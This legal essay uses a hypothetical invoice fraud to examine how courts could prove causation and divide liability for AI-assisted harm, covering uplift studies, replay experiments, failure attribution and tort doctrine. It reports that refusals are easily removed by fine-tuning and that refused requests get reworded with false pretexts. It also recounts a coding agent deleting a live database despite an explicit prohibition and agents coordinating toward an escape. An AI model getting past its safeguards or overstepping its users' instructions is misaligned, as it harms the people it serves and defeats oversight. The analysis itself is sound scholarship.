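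Safeguards create another mismatch. In the laboratory trial, the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Zhang's participants faced the usual safeguards, but nearly 90 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of trouble with them. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of that half needed at least three more attempts to get an answer. None of these trials randomly assigned people to the same model with or without safeguards, so none can show how much harm a safeguard prevents.

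The clinic would need a different comparison group for each defendant. One group would use the altered model, as the fraudster did. A second group would use the original model, to show what the fine-tuner contributed. For the claim against the base developer, a third group would use a model with the sturdier refusals, after a skilled person had tried to remove them. UK AISI found that simple techniques can cheaply remove the refusals from open-weight models, so the second and third groups might do almost as well as the first.

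Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic's cards state which configuration each test used. A claimant who cited a Mythos 5.1 result in a case about Fable 5.1 would show what the model could do, but not necessarily what it would have done for the public.

### From a completed task to a completed harm

Most studies test only part of what a wrongdoer has to do. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and the materials, so they did not have to find either. Paskov's interviewees said that researchers must narrow the possible routes to a harm before they can study any of them. Even if a study finds no uplift on one route, the model may still have helped on another.

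Small gains can compound over several steps. Suppose a fraud has four steps, and the model raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 60 per cent. The relative risk for any one step is 1.2, so the probability of necessity is only 17 per cent. The chance of completing all four rises from about 6 to about 13 per cent, giving a relative risk of 2.07 and a probability of necessity of 52 per cent. A claim based on a study of only one step would therefore fail the more-likely-than-not standard, even though the model's effect on the whole fraud narrowly meets it.

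A large gain at the first step can also disappear by the end if the model helps people pass that step who lack the skill for the second. This may partly explain the laboratory trial, where people with AI got further but did not finish more often. The RAND researchers saw a similar pattern among novices, whose gains were largest on the first questions of each simulated attack. An expert therefore can't simply multiply the ratios from studies of separate steps, because the people who reach the later steps with AI may be less skilled than those who reach them without it.

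Rare outcomes make uplift harder to measure. Studies normally aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. That takes about 2,300 people in each group to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per cent, and more than 23,000 to detect a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants across all groups. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, for which 153 people would have been enough, but saw only nine successes.

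The clinic's own study would have the same problem. Its hypothetical trial would need about 880 people in each group, instead of 100, to reliably detect the difference between 12 and 8 per cent. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, nearly five times what the clinic lost. An invoice study needs no laboratory, so it should cost far less per person, but the total might still be more than the claim is worth.

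### When the developer runs the study

The developer is usually best able to run these tests, since it has the model, the staff and the versions without safeguards. But it also has a reason not to run them, because a claimant can use the results against it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

Some evidence fits this worry. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be made public, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of their 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, although they had approached others. One interviewee complained that developers' cards often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a planning exercise.

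Developers also face other pressures to test their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models. A jury may also find it careless to release a powerful model without testing it. Anthropic states plainly in its September card that its model could help people make known weapons, so at least one developer has published a damaging conclusion despite the fear of lawsuits. That could change if claimants start winning cases with such documents.

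The incentive may reduce the quality of studies more than their number. A developer that has to publish something is safest with a small study that finds no significant difference. If a model doubled the success rate from 8 to 16 per cent, a study with 50 people in each group would miss the effect about three times in four, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift. A court should therefore ask how large an effect the study could have detected before giving a null result any weight.

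Using outside researchers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The METR post proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with AI companies sharing the cost or government institutes running them. No single company would then decide whether to commission evidence against itself.

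Probably nobody has run an invoice trial on the altered model in the clinic's case. The developer of the base model may have tested it for fraud before release, and the clinic's lawyers can ask for those results in the litigation, including unpublished ones. They should ask for the size of each group, the instructions to participants, the model version and safeguards tested, and the number of successes with and without the model. If the developer says only that uplift was "limited", the clinic's expert will have no numbers to put into the formula.

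## Telling apart the base model, the fine-tuning, the web search and the other tools

An uplift study can show that people forge better invoices with the altered model than without it, but the clinic is suing several firms and needs to know what each firm's component contributed. The base developer will blame the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner will reply that the search tool supplied the prices. An expert can test these claims with a replay experiment, which means running a recorded episode again with one component changed or switched off to see how often the result changes. Nobody can make the fraudster commit the same fraud again as if for the first time, but an expert can give the software the same request hundreds of times.

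### How a replay experiment works

The expert starts with the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident. This includes the user's prompts, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), every web page or tool result that reached the model, and the exact model version. It also includes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools. In the clinic's case, most of this would have to come from the hosting firm.

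Next, the expert rebuilds the system on an isolated computer, with a mock search tool that returns the recorded results, and runs it unchanged. If it no longer produces forgeries like the one the clinic received, the copy is not good enough to test. Otherwise, the expert changes one component, keeps everything else the same, and runs both versions many times. An accounts clerk who does not know which version produced which invoice then decides which invoices would pass as genuine. If usable forgeries appear much more often with the original component than without it, that component helped to cause them.

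Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for 96 incidents involving AI agents. In one, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had forbidden any changes. Reports attributed the deletion to a setup in which the agent's development work and the live site shared that database. The researchers built two versions of the setup that differed only in whether the agent's tests used the live database or a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one.

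Across all the incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the blamed cause present, and in at most 1 per cent without it. This is good evidence that the reports had mostly blamed the right thing. The headline figure, that 89 per cent of the 108 replications reproduced the harm, is less useful to a court because one harmful run was enough to count, and 39 of the successes came only after the researchers had tried older or weaker models or adjusted the set-up. A lawyer cross-examining an expert would ask how many set-ups the expert had tried before the harm appeared. In the main runs, 32 replications showed a statistically clear difference.

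A replay experiment is the obvious form for the simulations that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests as evidence of causation.

### Four versions of the clinic's system

Suppose the hosting firm kept the fraudster's prompts, and the expert runs them 100 times on each of four versions of the system.

| Version | Usable forgeries in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 5 |
| Base model with search | 10 |
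| Base model with fine-tuning | 60 |
| Base model with fine-tuning and search | 70 |

The fraudster used the version in the last row. Removing only the fine-tuning from it leaves 10 usable forgeries, and removing only the search leaves 60. The relative risk is 7 for the fine-tuning and about 1.2 for the search. The formula for the probability of necessity gives at least an 86 per cent chance that a forgery from the full system depended on the fine-tuning. For the search, it gives about 14 per cent, assuming that search never spoils a forgery that would otherwise have worked. The clinic could therefore show that the fine-tuning probably made the difference to the forgery, but not that the search did.

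With 100 runs of each version, even the 10-point gain from search might be due to chance, because its 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to 23 points. With 1,000 runs of each, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points. Extra runs are cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of testing one model on their whole set of replications at between $0.54 and $47.

The expert should also read the base model's failed attempts. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that modifying a model can raise its risks either by improving its capabilities or by weakening its safeguards. If the base model refused in 90 of its 95 failures, the fine-tuner mainly removed a safeguard, and the base model could already forge invoices. If the base model complied every time but wrote invoices that no clerk would pay, the fine-tuner taught it the skill. The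 scores are 5 and 60 in both cases, but the base developer is much more responsible when the fine-tuner only had to remove a safeguard.

### Dividing the effect between parts that work together

The separate effects of the fine-tuning and the search do not sum to their combined effect, because each makes the other more useful. For example, finding the supplier's prices helps little if the model refuses to write the invoice. Together, the fine-tuning and the search raise the number of usable forgeries from 5 to 70, a gain of 65. Adding only the fine-tuning to the base model gives 55 more, and adding only the search gives 5 more, for a total of 60. Removing only the fine-tuning from the full system gives 60 fewer, and removing only the search gives 10 fewer, for a total of 70.

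Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint gain among the components that produced it. Each component's share is the amount it adds when the components are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order | Fine-tuning adds | Search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then search | 55 | 10 |
| Search, then fine-tuning | 60 | 5 |
| Average | 57.5 | 7.5 |

The two averages add up to exactly 65. Each added component doubles the number of versions to test, so including the closed chatbot that polished the English would mean testing eight. Ten components would require 1,024 versions, and the expert would have to estimate the averages from a random sample of orders.

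*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same method to the steps of a single run. If a harm occurs only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents it, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. In an artificial example of this kind, where the true total effect was 0.91, the Shapley estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples, where the right answer was known in advance.

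### Why the base model does not fit the calculation

The Shapley calculation splits the 65 points added by the fine-tuning and the search between the two, and assigns the base model the 5 points it produced alone. Nothing runs without the base model, so the effect of the fine-tuning on its own cannot be measured.

An expert could still include the base model by scoring every version without it as zero. Averaging over the six possible orders of adding the three components then gives the base model 36.7 points out of 70, the fine-tuning 29.2 and the search 4.2. The base model's share has risen from 5 points to more than half, although no run came out differently. The electricity supply would get exactly as many points as the base model by the same method, because the system needs both, so the method is no guide to who should pay.

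Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest a simpler test. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, anyone can check whether it produces the harmful output under standard conditions. If it doesn't, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to whoever customised the model or to the setting in which it was used. On the clinic's figures, a score of 5 in 100 would largely clear the developer. But they also describe any output as the joint product of the base model and its customisation, and their test cannot show whether the fine-tuner removed a safeguard that was too easy to remove or added a new ability.

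The clinic would do better to replace the base model in its tests than to remove it. If it complains that the refusals were too weak, tortious-aspect causation calls for the same comparison as in an uplift study, using a version of the model with stronger refusals that a skilled person has tried to strip out. Suppose this version, with search added, still produces 65 usable forgeries in 100 runs. The missing safeguard then accounts for only 5 of the original 70, and the probability that it mattered to a given forgery is about 7 per cent. If the new version produces only 20, that probability is 71 per cent. Whether the fine-tuner's change nevertheless ends the developer's responsibility is a separate legal question.

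### Where a replay goes wrong

Shah explains that a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, partly because the arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests the computers are handling at once. Open weights have an advantage for the clinic here, because a model running alone on one's own machine can repeat itself exactly if the seed, the number that starts the random choices, is fixed. In either case, a single run proves little, so the expert has to compare how often each answer appears over many runs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, warns that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation of what an agent did.

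Repeated replays can also agree with one another but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated system at 24 points, restored each state five times, and continued with a fixed script in place of a language model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the system's tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. None of the errors changed the final result in this test, though it is not known whether that would hold with a real model making the decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a replay to report how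 often it matched the original run, and a court could reasonably demand the same.

Developers retire and update models, so the model available for testing may not be the one involved in the harm. In 23 of Wang and colleagues' replications, the five current models caused no harm but older or weaker ones did. One of these replications was based on an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. A developer that tested only its current model could truthfully tell a court that the harm did not occur in its tests, even if an older model had caused it.

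Web pages change too. A search today might return the supplier's new prices or news of the fraud. The expert can avoid this by using the results in the log, but a different model may search for something the fraudster's model never looked up, and the log won't contain results for that search.

A harder problem is that users adapt. The fraudster wrote the recorded prompts for a model that never refused. If the base model had refused, the fraudster would probably have reworded the request or claimed to be training accounts staff to spot fakes. Replaying the same prompts therefore makes the base model look safer than it was and exaggerates what the fine-tuning added. Suppose that allowing three rewordings raises the score of the base model with search from 10 to 30, while the full system stays at 70. The probability that the fine-tuning was necessary then falls from 86 to 57 per cent. The expert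 must also decide who rewords the prompts and how skilfully, which means guessing how persistent the fraudster was.

If the logs are incomplete, the expert has to fill the gaps. Wang and colleagues had no company's logs and used neutral settings where the reports gave no details. To check their work, they had another AI model rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rate of harm was about the same, but only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result, harm or no harm, in both versions. Two honest experts in the clinic's case could disagree just as often.

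Some episodes are impossible to rebuild in full. For the July break-in at Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues could reproduce only the first step, in which agents that could not finish their tasks began to coordinate. They ran 70 agents, half of them without a key they needed. When the configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for help there, but when it listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. The escape that followed in July depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which outsiders cannot copy.

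An expert may have to admit that the effects of the parts cannot be separated. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that replays failed conversations, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If the system still cannot isolate the cause, it records the failure as "multi-cause or unknown".

### Finding which agent went wrong

Many systems now divide a task among several agents, which may come from different companies. One may plan, another search, and another check the result. Researchers call finding the agent that went wrong "failure attribution". Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so most methods have a language model read the record and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. On Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs released in 2025, the best methods at first named the right step only about 14 per cent of the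 time, according to Shah.

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records and measured how much worse the methods did when they were given only what the agents wrote, not what the agents received. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had a model map how each step used the results of earlier ones before it chose a culprit. The table gives their results with the best of the three models they tried.

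| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72% | 53% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85% | 80% |

The clinic's lawyers would need to know which agent was at fault to choose a defendant, and which step went wrong to identify a careless act. An expert who names the wrong step in nearly half of test cases cannot offer their opinion alone as proof. In Chen's study, letting the method rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy slightly, from 30 to 33 per cent.

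The high scores in the last row probably overstate how well the method works. *Who&When Pro* created each failure by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then inserting one error, so each failure has a known and fairly clear cause. Real failures often have several plausible causes, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues, and some have causes outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 45 per cent of the hand-crafted failures in Who&When ended when a provider's content filter crashed the run. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so any method that has to name an agent will misidentify the cause.

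Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid human labels by testing each diagnosis. They restore the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, replace one action, and let the agent continue. Because some runs would have recovered anyway, they subtract the success rate of a placebo replay, in which the agent repeats its original action. The best of 13 leading models raised the success rate by 51 points across 62 failures, and 5 of the failures could not be repaired by any model. However, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a successful repair does not always identify the original cause. A later step may have been the easiest place to correct the problem.

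Researchers also disagree about what the decisive step is. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it had the job of catching the error and missed it. Suppose one agent invents a bank reference and a checking agent approves it. Deng and colleagues would blame the agent that invented the reference, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. Correcting either agent's mistake would have saved the run, so both mistakes meet the but-for test. Choosing between the two definitions requires a judgment about who was supposed to check, which replaying the run cannot provide.

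Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as the task and the information available; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. All three can contribute to the same incident. This approach is closer to how courts think about causation than looking for a single cause, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety.

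### How the law divides the bill

Courts have long had to divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, and Hilbert expects them to do so for AI by comparative fault, in which the judge or jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. He notes that if the defendants together caused a harm that cannot be divided, joint and several liability applies, and the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. England generally keeps joint and several liability for indivisible harm, while many American states have restricted or abolished it.

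The difference matters when a wrongdoer cannot be found. Suppose a jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the fraudster, 30 per cent to the fine-tuner, 10 per cent to the hosting firm and 10 per cent to the clinic, which paid without phoning its supplier. The clinic's own fault reduces its $400,000 claim by a tenth. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the remaining $360,000 from the hosting firm alone. Under several liability, it would get $120,000 from the fine-tuner and $40,000 from the hosting firm, and nobody would pay the fraudster's $200,000 share. States also differ on whether a jury may assign a share of fault to a criminal.

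A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim a contribution from the others, in England under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A&O Shearman gives the Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that is liable for a faulty AI diagnostic tool, even though it took all reasonable care, and must then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Replay experiments may be most useful in these disputes between defendants, because the companies have the models, the logs and the money to run them.

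A replay is evidence only of how much each party contributed to the harm, not of how blameworthy it was. In the clinic's replay, search received 7.5 points, but the jury assigned no fault to the search supplier because returning public information was not careless. The base developer could likewise receive more than half of the points and owe nothing if it had released the model with reasonable care. The fraudster received no points because every run began with the fraudster's prompts, yet deserves most of the blame. English judges weigh both contribution and blameworthiness, and the American Restatement's rules on apportionment are similar.

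Hilbert sees a gap in the law on how to divide liability, and suggests basing each party's share on how far its intentions shaped the harmful output. This would weigh heavily against a fine-tuner who set out to make a model for fraud. He offers as one precedent the American scheme for cleaning up polluted land, which he describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to run replay experiments themselves, and to keep the old models and logs that the experiments need.

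Even a perfect replay would not divide the clinic's loss into 57.5 parts for the fine-tuner and 7.5 for the search supplier, because those figures measure how often forgeries succeed, and the clinic lost its money only once. A court could divide the loss by causation if the clinic had made two payments, say $250,000 on an invoice from the altered model and $150,000 on one the fraudster typed by hand. The fine-tuner would then have a good argument that it owed nothing for the $150,000.

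## Harms with more causes than were needed

In a replay experiment, the expert may switch off one model and find that the fraud succeeds as often as before, because another model could do the same work. Lawyers call a harm overdetermined if it had more causes than were needed to produce it. A court that applied only the but-for test to such a harm could clear every defendant.

In one form of overdetermined harm, two models each give enough help and the wrongdoer uses both. Suppose the fraudster attached two documents to one email, an invoice from the altered model and a letter from a second company's model. Each announced a new bank account for the supplier. The clerk read both before paying, and either alone would have been convincing.

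Sometimes the wrongdoer uses one model when an equally good one was available. For example, the hosting firm might have offered a rival model at the same price that would have forged invoices just as readily.

Many small contributions can also add up to a harm. Suppose twenty companies each run a badly configured AI agent that keeps querying an ambulance service's dispatch system. Each agent sends 500 requests a second, making 10,000 in all, and the system fails at 6,000. A patient dies waiting for an ambulance. No single company's requests were enough to crash the system, and it would still have crashed if any one company had sent none.

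### Causes that were each enough

Under the but-for test, neither the invoice nor the letter caused the clinic's payment, because either alone would have persuaded the clerk. Courts rejected this kind of result long before AI. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the claimant's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, and Wisconsin's highest court held the railway liable for the whole loss.

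Under section 27 of the Restatement (Third), the modern version of this rule, each of several acts counts as a cause if it alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time. Section 27 concerns physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to financial loss before the clinic could treat both documents as causes of the payment. The clinic would still have to prove carelessness and tortious-aspect causation against each company.

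Section 27, read literally, does not cover the ambulance case, because no single company's requests were enough to cause the harm. The official comment extends the rule with an example in which three people carelessly lean on a parked car and it rolls over a cliff. Any two of them would have been heavy enough to move it, so each person is a cause as part of a sufficient pair.

The law professor Richard Wright had worked out the general principle in a 1985 article, *Causation in Tort Law*, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, which lawyers call the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. For the clinic, one such set contains the invoice, the email that carried it, the clerk's power to pay and the clinic's habit of not phoning suppliers, but not the letter. This set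 is enough to produce the payment, but would not be without the invoice, so the invoice is a cause. By the same reasoning, with the letter in place of the invoice, the letter is a cause too.

In the ambulance case, any twelve companies together send 6,000 requests a second, enough to crash the system. Without one of the twelve, the others send 5,500, and the system stays up. Every company belongs to some group of twelve, so every company is a cause.

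The test can treat even very small contributors as causes. Suppose a twenty-first company's agent sent only five requests a second. Those five and 5,995 of the others also form a set that is just large enough, so the twenty-first company is a cause. Section 36 of the Restatement deals with this by excluding anyone whose conduct made only a trivial contribution to such a set. It doesn't give a percentage, so a judge or jury must decide what is trivial.

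Wright's test is also easier to apply to machines than to people. An engineer can measure how many requests crash a server, but nobody can list conditions that guarantee a clerk will pay. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. In such cases, a court would have to accept a set of conditions that makes the harm very likely.

### What counts as a substantial factor

When a harm had more causes than were needed, many American courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing it. Section 431 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965, made careless conduct a legal cause if it was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm and no other rule excused the defendant. Under section 432, conduct was not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway, except where two active forces were each enough to cause it. This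 was mostly the but-for test with an exception for cases like the two fires. The Restatement (Third) abandoned the phrase "substantial factor", which its drafters thought had confused courts.

State law still uses the substantial factor test, but with different meanings. In California, the Judicial Council's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

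That sentence can decide an overdetermined case. Under the official guidance, judges should omit it if several independent forces operated at once and each was enough to cause the harm, as with the clinic's two attachments. The ambulance case fits less well, since no company's requests were enough on their own. A lawyer for any one of them would ask the judge to include the sentence, and a jury that applied it literally would have to clear all twenty companies.

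Judges elsewhere face a similar choice between jury instructions. In *Haas v. Estate of Carter*, which later reached the Oregon Supreme Court, the claimants asked for an instruction covering factors that would each have been sufficient to cause the harm. The trial judge refused and gave only the but-for instruction.

The California Supreme Court set a low threshold in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), about a shipyard worker who died of lung cancer after breathing asbestos from many firms' products. Nobody could tell which firm's fibres had started the cancer. The court held that his family did not have to identify them and needed only to prove, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in adding to the risk of cancer. The verdict against Owens-Illinois stood even though the jury had assigned it only 1.2 per cent of the fault.

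The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) is a separate jury instruction for asbestos cancer claims, so *Rutherford*'s rule on risk does not automatically extend to AI. If a court did extend it, each ambulance defendant would face a serious risk of liability, because its 500 of the 10,000 requests are 5 per cent of the traffic, about four times Owens-Illinois's share of the fault.

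The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014). Timothy Bostic had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after exposure to asbestos from several products. The court agreed that his family did not have to meet the but-for test. But it rejected the theory that any exposure at all is a substantial factor, and required scientific evidence of roughly how much asbestos came from the defendant's product. Without direct proof of causation, the family also had to show that exposure to that product had more than doubled his risk.

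By analogy, the ambulance claim would probably fail in Texas. One agent sending 500 requests a second to a system that can handle almost 6,000 does not double the risk of a crash. Adding those 500 requests to 9,500 others doesn't either, because the system has already failed. The doubling rule works poorly for harms with a threshold, because each contribution measured by itself appears to have no effect.

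### When a criminal statute requires more

Showing that something contributed to a harm may not be enough to prove causation if the claim or charge rests on a federal statute. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after taking it with several other drugs. Federal law imposed a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough because "results from" requires but-for causation, at least where the drug was not sufficient by itself to cause the death.

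A small contribution can pass the *Burrage* test. If a person has taken nearly enough drugs to die and one more dose proves fatal, that dose is a but-for cause, however much the others contributed. The government lost in *Burrage* because nobody could say that the victim would have lived if he had not taken the heroin.

*The Causation Canon* (Sperino, 2023) argues that the Supreme Court now reads almost any causal wording in a statute as a but-for requirement. The paper dates this practice to 2013 and says it was not certain until 2020, although the Court has presented it as ancient. An AI company whose model was one of several contributors to a harm might therefore be liable in negligence under a state's substantial-factor test, but not under a federal statute on the same evidence. Legislators who want a statute to reach contributing models can avoid this problem by writing "contributed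 to" instead of "resulted from".

### Material contribution in England

English courts can instead apply the material contribution test. The leading authority is *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish case in which a steelworker developed lung disease from silica dust. The employer was at fault for the dust from its grinders but not for the dust from its hammers. The worker won because the grinders had produced more than a negligible amount of the dust that caused the disease.

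Murray and Crawford, in *Material Contribution, in fact… where do we stand?*, list the conditions for the rule. The harm must be indivisible, the wrongful cause must probably have contributed to it, and it must be scientifically impossible to measure how much. The causes must also be cumulative, like dust building up in the lungs, rather than alternatives. Murray and Crawford trace the idea to an 1866 case in which six paper mills polluted one river and each blamed the other five. The court held that every mill that had materially contributed was liable.

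In its final Legal Statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" against using the rule for AI harms, Mishcon de Reya reports. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the Taskforce's example. Two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river, and together the discharges take pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, the rule is not needed, because stopping either plant would have prevented the harm. The rule is needed if there are three plants and the discharges from any two would have been enough to cross the threshold.

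Lawyers also describe the rule's limits differently. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) limits it to harms that several wrongdoers caused together and that would not have happened without their collective acts. That is narrower than *Bonnington*, which involved one careless employer and some dust that was no one's fault. Mishcon de Reya describes contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own, which would cover the twenty ambulance defendants but not the clinic's two documents.

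In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a worker with Parkinson's disease blamed a solvent. The Court of Appeal confirmed that anyone who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it, according to the law report by ICLR, which publishes England's official law reports. The worker lost because the evidence showed that the solvent was a risk factor for the disease, but not that it had contributed to his. In 2026 the High Court applied the same distinction to deaths from Covid-19 in care homes. The claimants could not link the infections to virus particles for which the defendants were to blame, according to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The clinic therefore could not succeed merely by proving that the closed chatbot makes fraud more likely in general.

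In *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), a case about a suicide, the Court of Appeal also set the order in which to apply the tests. LexisNexis reports that a court should first try to decide the case on the but-for test, and turn to material contribution only if it cannot reach a conclusion for either side. This order suits cases with uncertain facts better than overdetermined ones. In the ambulance case, the system would certainly have crashed even if any one company had not been involved, so a judge who followed the order strictly would find for all twenty companies and never reach material contribution, the test designed to help.

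Better technical evidence can also hurt a claimant. If replays show that the chatbot's polishing made the difference in only 3 of 100 runs, a judge can decide against the clinic on the but-for test. Without replays, the judge might be unable to tell whether the test is met, and might then consider material contribution.

The Taskforce's more generous view relies partly on the UK Supreme Court. Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) both report that the Court recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle, but neither names the decision. The closest match is probably *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (January 2021). Businesses had insured themselves against losses from cases of disease, typically within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same Covid-19 restrictions even without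 the few cases in any one area.

The Court rejected the argument. It treated every earlier case of illness as a separate and equally effective cause of the restrictions, so one local case was enough. It also refused to weigh local cases against all the others, because nobody could divide the resulting loss between them. To explain why the but-for test fails, the judges imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. Each person's push was a cause, although none was necessary or sufficient.

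The twenty ambulance defendants are in much the same position as the people pushing the bus. But *Arch* was about what particular insurance contracts covered, and the Court limited its conclusion to those contracts and the facts of that case. A judge in a negligence claim could follow the reasoning but would not be bound by it.

Judges may also worry about how many defendants the rule would bring in. Holt (2026), in *Material contribution*, suggests applying the rule to companies that emit greenhouse gases. New Zealand's Supreme Court let a claim of that kind against seven companies go forward in *Smith v Fonterra* in 2024, but the government announced in May 2026 that it would change the law to block such claims. Holt also cites research that found more than 80 climate suits against major emitters since 2015, none of which had succeeded on both the facts and the law. Claims over a harm to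 which millions of chatbot conversations each contributed a little, such as a general decline in trust in written documents, would meet the same resistance.

### "He would have used another model"

The developer of the base model that was altered may concede that its model wrote the invoices, but argue that the fraudster would otherwise have used the rival model. The tests differ more on this defence than on anything else.

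| Test | Both models used, either enough | Equal model left unused | Many small contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | The model used is not a cause, if the fraudster would have switched | None is a cause |
| Restatement (Third), sections 27 and 36 | Both are causes | Same as but-for, because only one act occurred | Each is a cause unless trivial |
| Wright's test | Both are causes | The model used is a cause | Each is a cause |
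| California's CACI 430 | Both can be causes, without the optional sentence | Not a cause, with the optional sentence | Depends on whether the judge includes the sentence |
| English material contribution | Unsettled | No help to the claimant, because alternatives do not accumulate | Each may be a cause if more than negligible |

The defendant needs more than a guess that the fraud would have happened anyway. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the fraudster would have looked for another model, an 80 per cent chance that the search would have turned up one as good, and an 85 per cent chance that the fraud would then have worked. The probability that the clinic would have lost its money anyway is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 48 per cent. If the fraud would have failed without any model, the clinic still narrowly proves causation, with a probability of about 52 per cent. Multiplying uncertain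 steps, which usually weakens a claimant's case, here weakens the defence.

The main argument for counting the substitute is that damages should put the claimant where it would have been if the defendant had been careful. If the clinic would have lost $400,000 to the same fraudster on the same day, the developer's carelessness left the clinic no worse off. Robertson's method, which changes only the defendant's conduct and lets everything else happen as it would have, gives the same result. A second, practical argument is that making a developer pay for a harm it could not have prevented may lead it to withhold a useful model without protecting anyone.

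However, the model that the fraudster actually used did write the invoices, and the rival did nothing. Wright's test reflects this difference by counting only conditions that actually occurred. The defence also invites speculation about what a criminal who has disappeared would have chosen. It creates bad incentives too, because each careless developer is better protected when more of the industry is careless. If five developers carelessly release equally dangerous models, each can point to the other four, and the victims recover nothing from any of them.

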